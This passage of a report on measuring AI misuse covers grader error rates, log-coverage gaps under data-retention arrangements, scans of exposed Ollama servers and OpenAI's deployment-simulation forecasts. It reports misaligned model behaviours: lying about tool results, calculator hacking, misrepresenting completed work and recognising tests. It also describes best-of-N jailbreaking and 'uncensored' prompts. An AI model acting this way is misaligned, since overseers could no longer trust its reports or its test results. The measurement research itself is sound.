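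Error rates can also change when the model does. Edwards and colleagues require that error rates carry over from the validation data to the data under study, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that they can differ greatly between models. He had the same graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader that does no better than guessing. For one grader, it was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. When he used one set of error rates for both models' biology answers, a corrected comparison indicated with high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate.

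A developer could make the same mistake when it compares usage before and after a model update. Suppose the true prevalence stays at 0.0626% and the grader's sensitivity stays at 80%, but the new model's replies are easier to grade, so specificity rises from 99.9% to 99.95%. The observed prevalence falls from 0.15% to 0.10%. If the developer corrects the new figure with the old error rates, it gets almost zero and concludes that the problem has gone away. To avoid this, it would need to measure the grader's error rates again on conversations with the new model.

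### Events that are rare or never seen

Reviewers can measure precision from the flagged conversations, but to measure sensitivity they also need cases that the grader missed, and a random sample may contain none. **By the rule of three, if an event does not appear in n randomly chosen conversations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its prevalence is about 3/n.** The chance of seeing no cases among n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the prevalence, and this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

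If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find no attempt to get help with a biological weapon, the prevalence could still be as high as 0.03%. On a service with 10 million conversations a week, that would be 3,000 attempts a week. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, reviewers would have to read three million conversations and find no attempts. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attempt. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles.

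Developers can find more cases for the same effort by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a detector gives high risk scores to 10,000 of a million conversations and low scores to the other 990,000. Reviewers read 1,000 from each group and find 50 cases of misuse among the high scores and one among the low scores. The raw share, 51 out of 2,000, would put prevalence at 2.6%, which is far too high. Each conversation has to count for as many as it represents:

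| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Each one represents | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | | 51 | 1,490 |

The reweighted prevalence is 0.15%. At that rate, a plain random sample of 2,000 would have contained about three cases, too few to show much about who misuses the service and how. The enriched sample has 51. But about two thirds of the estimate comes from the single case in the low-score group, where the true number could plausibly be from 25 to about 5,500. If reviewers had found no cases in that group, the estimated total would have been 500, and by the rule of three there could still have been almost 3,000 more in that group. A developer in this position should spend more of its reviewing time on the low scores, even though those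 reviews will turn up few cases.

Dobi and colleagues use a finer version of this method at Pinterest. A post's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its views and its risk score, and the estimate divides each sampled post's contribution by that chance. The score helps determine which posts are reviewed but is never used as a label, and every post has some chance of selection, even if it has no score. If the scores get worse, the margin of error usually widens, but the estimate does not become systematically biased.

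The grader's mistakes do not cancel out in this way. In the example above, one false positive among the low scores would add 990 cases that never happened. When Pinterest's measured prevalence jumps, staff rerun the labelling on the same posts and send the posts that most affect the result to specialists before accepting that the change is real.

### Analysing logs without reading conversations

All these methods require someone to check at least some labels against the conversations themselves, which may contain medical details or company secrets. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study usage without having staff read the conversations. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. The software then groups similar answers into clusters, and a model writes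 a title and summary for each one. Before analysts see the results, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information.

Clio is good at finding patterns that nobody thought to look for. In one case, it grouped together many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checks conversations one at a time would have missed the abuse. Anthropic investigated and removed the accounts for coordinated abuse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio sorted 94% into the right category.

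It is much less suitable for rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues write that it can't find an isolated example of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent. The minimum cluster size protects individuals by hiding such examples. Anthropic switches this protection off for its own safety investigations, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts, so the company can see more than it shows outsiders.

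Anthropic let outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, for *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They wrote the questions but never saw the conversations. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The teams first tested their questions on a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked well there failed on real Claude traffic.

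Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that if a question asks what problem occurred in a conversation and has no option for "none", the model will report a problem in every conversation. The instructions for writing summaries also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up in an "overconfidence" cluster. Anthropic therefore advises against using these clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is. To measure prevalence, it recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the clusters only to understand what each category contains.

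The pilot also excluded business and API customers, and Anthropic redacted or removed clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. These redactions and removals affected less than 5% of conversations in each study. Withholding instructions for evading a filter is reasonable, but it removes some of the best evidence on how safeguards fail.

A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and could not. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that layers of informal privacy protection are enough, and argue for formal guarantees.

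### When the grader shares the safeguard's blind spots

A language model that grades conversations may misjudge the same ones as the safeguard it is meant to check. Tamkin and colleagues used Claude to score how concerning each conversation was, treated the scores as correct, and compared them with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across clusters of conversations, the scores and flags had a correlation of 0.71, out of a maximum of 1.

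Anthropic could use the disagreements between Claude and the classifiers to improve the classifiers. The classifiers had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless requests for help with CVs. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. But the comparison could not reveal harmful conversations that both Claude and the classifiers had missed.

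Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and 200 of them use slang that neither the filter nor the grader detects. The grader identifies the other 800 as harmful, and the filter blocks 720 of those. The developer calculates a sensitivity of 90%, but the filter blocks only 72% of all 1,000 harmful conversations. The developer's estimate of prevalence is also a fifth too low.

Human reviewers can find such cases by reading conversations that both models passed as harmless, chosen at random or with extra weight on languages and topics where the models are weak. The reviewers need a clear rubric, because experts also disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses to users in distress were desirable. These were difficult cases, and agreement on ordinary conversations is probably much higher, but a single expert's opinion is not reliable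 enough to measure error rates of a tenth of a percent. Developers can also add invented conversations with known answers to the sample. If the grader misses the harmful ones, its sensitivity is too low, though this only tests for kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

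## Which deployments do the logs leave out?

A random sample of a developer's logs supports conclusions only about the traffic in those logs. Some use is never logged. Other conversations are logged, but the developer either has promised that its staff won't read them or leaves them out of published studies. The table orders deployments from those developers see best to those they can't see at all.

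| Deployment | What the developer stores | Safeguards that still operate | Who could measure them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts that opt out of training | Conversations | All | Developer |
| Temporary chats | Conversations, for a limited time | All, within that time | Developer |
| Business accounts | Usually conversations | Refusals, filters, monitoring | Developer and customer |
| Ordinary API use | Requests and replies, often for 30 days | Refusals, filters, monitoring, anything the customer adds | Developer for API traffic, customer for its own product |
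| API use with zero data retention | No content, with narrow exceptions | Refusals, checks on single exchanges | Mainly the customer |
| Models resold by a cloud provider | Depends on the contract | Refusals, filters at the customer's chosen settings | Cloud provider and customer |
| The developer's own agents | Whatever it chooses to log | Whatever it chooses to switch on | Developer |
| Self-hosted open-weight models | Nothing | Refusals, unless someone has removed them | Whoever runs the copy |

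### Consumer, business and API accounts

OpenAI trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Opting out of training doesn't by itself switch off a filter or stop safety monitoring, so OpenAI can still count these users when it estimates prevalence. But a study that drew only on conversations available for training would miss them, and people who discuss their health or a crime may be especially likely to opt out.

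Temporary chats don't appear in a user's history, but OpenAI has said it may keep a copy of them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Zero data retention has never applied to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI should therefore be able to include temporary chats in a weekly sample. It could not regrade them with a better grader a year later, so any trend corrected that way would leave them out.

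Businesses' conversations are often in the logs too. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's enterprise chat product already has standard retention. But outside researchers may still be unable to study these conversations, and the Anthropic Insights pilot excluded them. Figures from consumer accounts are a poor substitute, since people probably discuss suicide less at work and handle company passwords more.

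According to OpenAI's documentation, abuse monitoring logs for API traffic can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and are kept for up to 30 days by default. The documentation lists no such retention for some API uses, such as audio transcription.

OpenAI also sees only the requests its customers pass on. Suppose the users of a tutoring app make 100 harmful requests. The app's own filter stops 70, the other 30 go to OpenAI, and OpenAI's filter stops 15 of those. OpenAI would calculate a sensitivity of 50% from its logs, although the two filters together stopped 85% of the harmful requests. Only the tutoring company has the records to work out the higher figure, and it may have no reason to do so.

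### Zero data retention

OpenAI offers zero data retention only to customers it has approved. Trained refusals and classifiers that check one exchange at a time still operate under it, because neither depends on storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions one exception to the promise not to store content in a footnote. The company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legal reporting.

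OpenAI could still publish how much of this traffic its classifiers check and how much they flag. It could not say how many flags were correct or how many cases the classifiers missed, because its staff have no sample to read. The customers could find out if they kept their own copies of the traffic. OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, but this does not require them to measure misuse.

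An estimate that ignores this traffic can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose 70% of API requests are in the logs and reviewers find misuse in 0.10% of those requests. If the misuse rate in the other 30% could be anywhere from zero to 0.5%, the rate for the whole API is between 0.07% and 0.22%. Reading more logs would hardly narrow that range, because almost all the uncertainty comes from requests the developer can't read.

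There are arguments for both ends of the range. Approval should keep out many fraudsters, and a bank's employees have little reason to ask for help with phishing. But anyone planning serious misuse has a reason to want an account without stored records. Outsiders can also gain access to an approved customer's account, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports cases of misuse that involved credentials stolen from enterprises.

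### Private Safety Processing

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find misuse that no single exchange reveals. Its examples include people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop. The existing checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each exchange separately. The Next Web describes a set of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

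Anthropic describes best-of-N jailbreaking as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of such variations and an attacker sends 300. On average, three get through, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. Counting requests would still give the filter a block rate of about 99%, even though the attack very probably succeeded. Software that could compare all 300 prompts would probably recognise the attack early.

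Someone has to keep the prompts to make that comparison. Under Private Safety Processing, they stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and can share content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

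"Zero data retention" therefore no longer means that no record exists. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining something. The change improves measurement, because a customer that stores the content can check the alerts against it.

In its November 2026 documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular approved customers for particular models. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI then keeps encrypted content on infrastructure it manages, but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that classifiers flag. An auditor who asks only whether a customer is approved for zero data retention could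 easily be wrong about what OpenAI keeps and whether its staff can read it.

Private Retention may also include a sample of requests for automated safety review. If OpenAI draws that sample at random, a language model could grade it to estimate prevalence. But the Rogan-Gladen correction requires the grader's error rates, and OpenAI would have to measure those on other traffic, where they may differ.

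Outsiders can verify little of this. They can read OpenAI's description, and its documentation refers to a technical white paper. A customer can measure precision by reviewing the alerts on its own account. With OpenAI's agreement, the customer could also run simulated attacks spread over several accounts and count how many produce an alert. Neither test would show how the system performs for other customers, and an outsider would need to know how much traffic the system covers to calculate its reach. Gogia thinks the design is feasible and that verification is the hard part.

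Assessors inside the company could find out more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If their access extends to Private Safety Processing, they could check its coverage figures.

OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which processes customers' prompts in isolated hardware so that OpenAI can't see them. iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that only a small group of companies had access in November, while Private Safety Processing had begun rolling out in September. Customers are supposed to be able to verify the isolation independently, which would provide evidence about privacy but wouldn't show how many attacks the safety system misses.

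### Retention rules at Anthropic

Under an earlier, stricter rule, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offered them, starting on 9 June 2026. Customers with zero data retention could keep it for older models. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them.

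In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 as a temporary measure. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this mainly to customers' own internal business applications and specifies that real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic. The planned replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. iXBT reports that the replacement had reached beta by late November.

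| Arrangement | Where the content is | Can the developer's staff read it? | Who receives a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's infrastructure | Only if the customer shares it | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | Yes, content that classifiers flag | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag | Anthropic |
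| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all privacy options on | Customer's cloud account | No review by Anthropic staff required | Customer |

Sending flags to the customer is useful when an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials, but much less so when the customer set up the account to commit fraud. In that case, OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what signal, if any, Anthropic receives.

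The changes at Anthropic also complicate comparisons over time. If the company finds fewer attacks spread over several accounts in October than in July, it may be because some customers switched to zero data retention. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to publish the share of traffic under each arrangement alongside its counts.

### Cloud resale and adjustable filters

Who holds the records of a model's use can depend on where the customer buys access. If a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data that has to be retained stays with that cloud provider. If it uses Claude Platform on AWS, another Amazon route, Anthropic handles the retained data as it would for its own API. An auditor therefore has to ask which contract the customer has as well as which model it uses.

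Cloud customers may also be able to change the filters. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by default blocked content of medium or high severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers could change the thresholds but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Google let customers of its Gemini models set a threshold for each category or turn the adjustable filters off, though its block on child sexual abuse material stayed on. On Amazon's Bedrock, customers had to set up the filters, called Guardrails, and could adjust their strength. The providers may have changed these settings since.

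A customer may have good reasons to loosen a filter. A company that moderates violent posts, for example, needs a model that will process them. But when customers can change the settings, a provider can't infer a filter's reach from offering it, or even from the number of customers who use it. If 900 of 1,000 customers keep the default, and the 100 who turn the filter off send 40% of the traffic, the filter is on for 90% of customers but only 60% of requests. The cloud provider could calculate this easily because it has both the settings and the traffic figures, but the model's developer may have neither.

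### The developer's own agents

Developers also use their models internally, for instance as agents that write code and run experiments. They can log as much of this use as they like, but user statistics don't include it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.

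OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors its frontier models in "most" settings, both inside and outside the company, and in every internal deployment where they can use tools. That is useful to know, but it doesn't give the share of outputs monitored. If nine of ten settings are monitored and the tenth produces half of all outputs, "most settings" is accurate, but monitoring covers 50% of outputs.

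### What an internet scan can find

Developers receive no logs from self-hosted copies of their models, so researchers have to look for the servers from outside. The largest such effort covered here is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines, to find servers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on your own hardware.

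Over 293 days, scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Each observation means only that a scan found a host, not that anyone sent it a prompt. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) had more than 100 observations each and produced nearly 76% of the total, while 36% of hosts appeared only once. The number online on a typical day was therefore probably far below 175,108.

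The number of hosts also differs from the number of users. One server might handle a whole company's questions, while another might belong to someone who tried a model once and forgot to turn it off. A home connection's internet address may change, so a scan that identifies hosts by address can count one computer several times. Strangers may also use an exposed server without the owner's knowledge. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could generate spam or phishing messages this way while the owner pays for the electricity. The scan doesn't count prompts, so it can't provide the share of risky requests that the formula for overall protection needs.

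At least 201 hosts had standard "uncensored" system prompts, which tell the model to disregard its safety training. The researchers could read a host's prompt only if it was visible in the server's replies, as TechInformed also explains, and SentinelLABS does not say what share of hosts this was. Dividing 201 by all 175,108 hosts gives about 0.1%, which could therefore understate the share that had removed their safeguards. Among hosts with readable prompts, the rate would be about 1% if there were 20,000 of them and about 10% if there were 2,000.

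SentinelLABS rightly calls 201 a lower bound. It searched for standard templates, so it could have missed instructions written from scratch. An operator can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and then needs no special prompt. However, the 201 are only attempts to remove a safeguard, and some may have failed, because a prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training doesn't always work.

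Private servers are a larger gap. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the scan misses anyone who hasn't changed that setting. It also misses companies that keep their servers behind a firewall or use a different program. It covers only Ollama servers that their owners exposed to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. We can't tell from the scan whether those servers are misused more than private ones. They could be, since any criminal who finds one can use it, but careful criminals may keep their own servers private.

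Different scans can also give very different totals. According to TechInformed, a 2025 study by Cisco, a network equipment company, found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers using another search tool. The gap between that total and SentinelLABS's 175,108 doesn't show growth, because the methods differed and SentinelLABS accumulated hosts over most of a year. If two scans covered the same period, researchers could use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many exposed servers both had missed, but the estimate would still leave out private servers.

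The scan is more useful for deciding which models to test. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count SentinelLABS used, and 72% of the models were in a 4-bit format, which is compressed to fit on cheaper hardware. Outside researchers can download those models in that format and measure how often they refuse harmful requests. The results would describe the safeguards that many operators start with, but not how many operators had changed them.

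### Download counts

Sites that distribute open-weight models often publish download counts. Unlike the Ollama scan, these counts include copies that end up on private machines, but one download can represent almost any amount of use. Automated software tests may fetch the same model thousands of times, and many people download a model and never run it. A hosting company may download it once and serve a million users. The counts also exclude copies that people pass on or get from another site.

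Downloads are close to worthless as a measure of how much a model is used. They can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model has 500,000 downloads, 450,000 of them from automated tests, and another has 20,000, one of them by a company that builds the model into a popular app. The second model could easily have more users.

Changes over time are somewhat more informative if the site counts downloads the same way throughout and the share of automated traffic is stable. A steep rise in downloads of a new model probably means more people are trying it. A fall is harder to interpret because people can keep using copies they already have. For example, if a developer withdraws a model after discovering a fault in its safeguards, downloads from the official page may drop to zero while use of existing copies continues.

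Download counts may be most useful for comparing an original model with versions whose publishers advertise that they have removed its refusals. If such a version goes from 1% to 10% of the model family's downloads, demand for copies without safeguards has probably grown. To estimate how much of the family's use happens without safeguards, researchers would still need to know how much people use each version, for example from a survey of people who run them.

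## Can public conversations stand in for private logs?

Outside researchers can test any model they can download or reach through an API, but they lack realistic prompts. Real conversations are in private logs, and the failure rate on invented prompts may be far from the rate in ordinary use. But some people have agreed to make their chats public, and in 2026 OpenAI checked how well one collection of these chats predicts what its models do on ChatGPT. The check builds on a method OpenAI developed for its own logs.

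### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI researchers describe this method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They pick a random message that a user sent to an existing model and keep only the conversation through that message. A new model then writes the next reply. If a student spent five messages on an essay and then asked for sources, the new model gets the whole exchange up to that request, including the old model's answers, and responds to the request.

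A language model grades the new replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader marks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates. They measure error as a ratio:

**error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)**

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two.

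The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

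### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Actual rates ranged from about one to several hundred replies per 100,000, so anyone who knew that extremist content is rare and invented facts are common could have achieved a high correlation. The correlation would also stay at 0.91 if every forecast were three times too high. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which is more informative.

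Williams and colleagues compared the simulation forecasts with the "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. These are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the nine categories with such tests, there were 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold between successive models. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model passed every test, so the tests could not predict any change. When small changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

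Difficult prompts are also a poor guide to how often violations occur. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult tests on non-violent wrongdoing, and the researchers' formula converted that result into an estimate of 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the 12.0 that simulation had predicted.

The next table gives some of the other results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

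| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first column of figures is itself a forecast, since a developer could simply assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Simulation did no better than this overall. The researchers scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed number of flagged replies, K out of N:

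**loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N**

Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. It did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold and in only three of the nine that changed less. This is encouraging for anyone worried about sudden changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

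The average depends heavily on common behaviours. The poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened simulation's average about 70 times as much as the better forecast for extremism improved it. Because of a transcription error, the team had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting it turned a small average advantage for simulation into a small disadvantage, though neither difference was statistically significant.

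The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. With the same model and prompts, any remaining discrepancy beyond sampling noise had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

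OpenAI has since changed its simulation. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that replaying a model's own conversations now gives a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But because of the changes, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. To build a track record, a developer that keeps improving its method has to preserve the old version until it has checked that version's forecasts.

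### Replacing private logs with WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats anonymously. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the models' actual rates on ChatGPT.

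Forecasts from WildChat's public conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a behaviour's actual rate were 10 per 100,000, an average error would put the forecast at about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and about 18 or 6 with the private conversations. Using WildChat to tell which of two models was better gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

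Two of the researchers added GPT-5 and an older model, o3, in a companion blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). The post tracks 19 categories, so its figures differ from the paper's.

| WildChat result | Paper, three models | Blog post, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors | 2.44-fold on average | 95% of forecasts within about 11-fold |
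| Comparing models | Better of two identified 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour, grader sees reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| The same, reasoning hidden | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

WildChat is good enough for rough estimates of failure rates. An auditor could usually use it to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to verify a company's claim that a rate is 0.02% rather than 0.04%.

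Public conversations are less reliable for direction and ranking, which are the same problem when the two models are a new release and its predecessor. An auditor who relied on WildChat would rank the two models wrongly more than a third of the time. The closest figure for private data is the 20 correct directions out of 27 (74%), which covers only disallowed content. Because both models answer the same prompts, a bias that raises both rates by the same factor cancels out of the comparison, though it would still distort an estimate of either rate.

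Stability is the weakest point, because people now use AI for tasks that hardly appear in WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. That figure can't be on the same scale as the 3.6-fold average in the table, because that average covers eight misaligned behaviours and these six are most of them. The exact size of the gap is therefore unclear, but a separate statistical measure also showed significantly larger errors for these categories.

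WildChat's users were unusual too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they needed no account and did not face the usual rate limits, which may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned or people who wanted to test its boundaries. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that this setup may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests. But people who know that researchers will publish their chats may avoid private subjects. These biases could make some categories look too common and others too rare, so no single correction factor would work for all of them.

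A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but an auditor can't simply switch to it. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, which makes it less suitable for studying harmful requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes late in the period, caused by near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation, and used only conversations from before September 2024.

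### When the grader cannot see the model's reasoning

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's graders read this reasoning when they look for misaligned behaviour, but outside researchers usually can't. Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader to see how much this matters. The average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few categories the test could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

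The error also varies widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. In the blog post's analysis, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because outsiders can see that an answer sounds confident, but often only the reasoning shows that the model had doubts. By contrast, they can judge hateful content from the reply alone.

### Comparing models from different companies

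Public prompts make it possible to compare models from competing companies, which can't share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception. The WildChat results and the Petri scores ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven models in the same order.

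Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check. Without the other companies' private data, nobody can tell whether the ranking matches how their models behave with real users.

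### Can models tell that they are in a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, so these figures measure how recognisable the material is, not whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

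The researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the tasks. This reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. On every measure, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

These were mostly chats, and agents are harder to replay because they edit files and use networks. OpenAI has another language model imitate the agent's tool responses. That model has access to the original session and a copy of the code. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from several models, so part of the gap may come from the models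 rather than the simulation.

In this replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not seem to explain Astra's better result, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

Such remarks also occur in real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter attributes some of them to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it.

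### Shared graders and very rare harms

OpenAI used the same graders for the forecasts and the actual rates, so any misbehaviour they miss lowers both and does not count as a forecasting error. The comparison also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic, excluding, among other things, API use, business accounts and users who had opted out of training. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict other companies' models less well. Another developer could check this by repeating the test on its own traffic.

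Replaying either public or private conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare harms. By the rule of three, if 100,000 replayed WildChat conversations contain no case of a behaviour, its rate could still be as high as 0.003%. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million.

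Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as Pinterest does when it samples risky posts. That would help with rare failures that existing prompts can trigger, but not with requests that nobody has made yet because no earlier model could carry them out.

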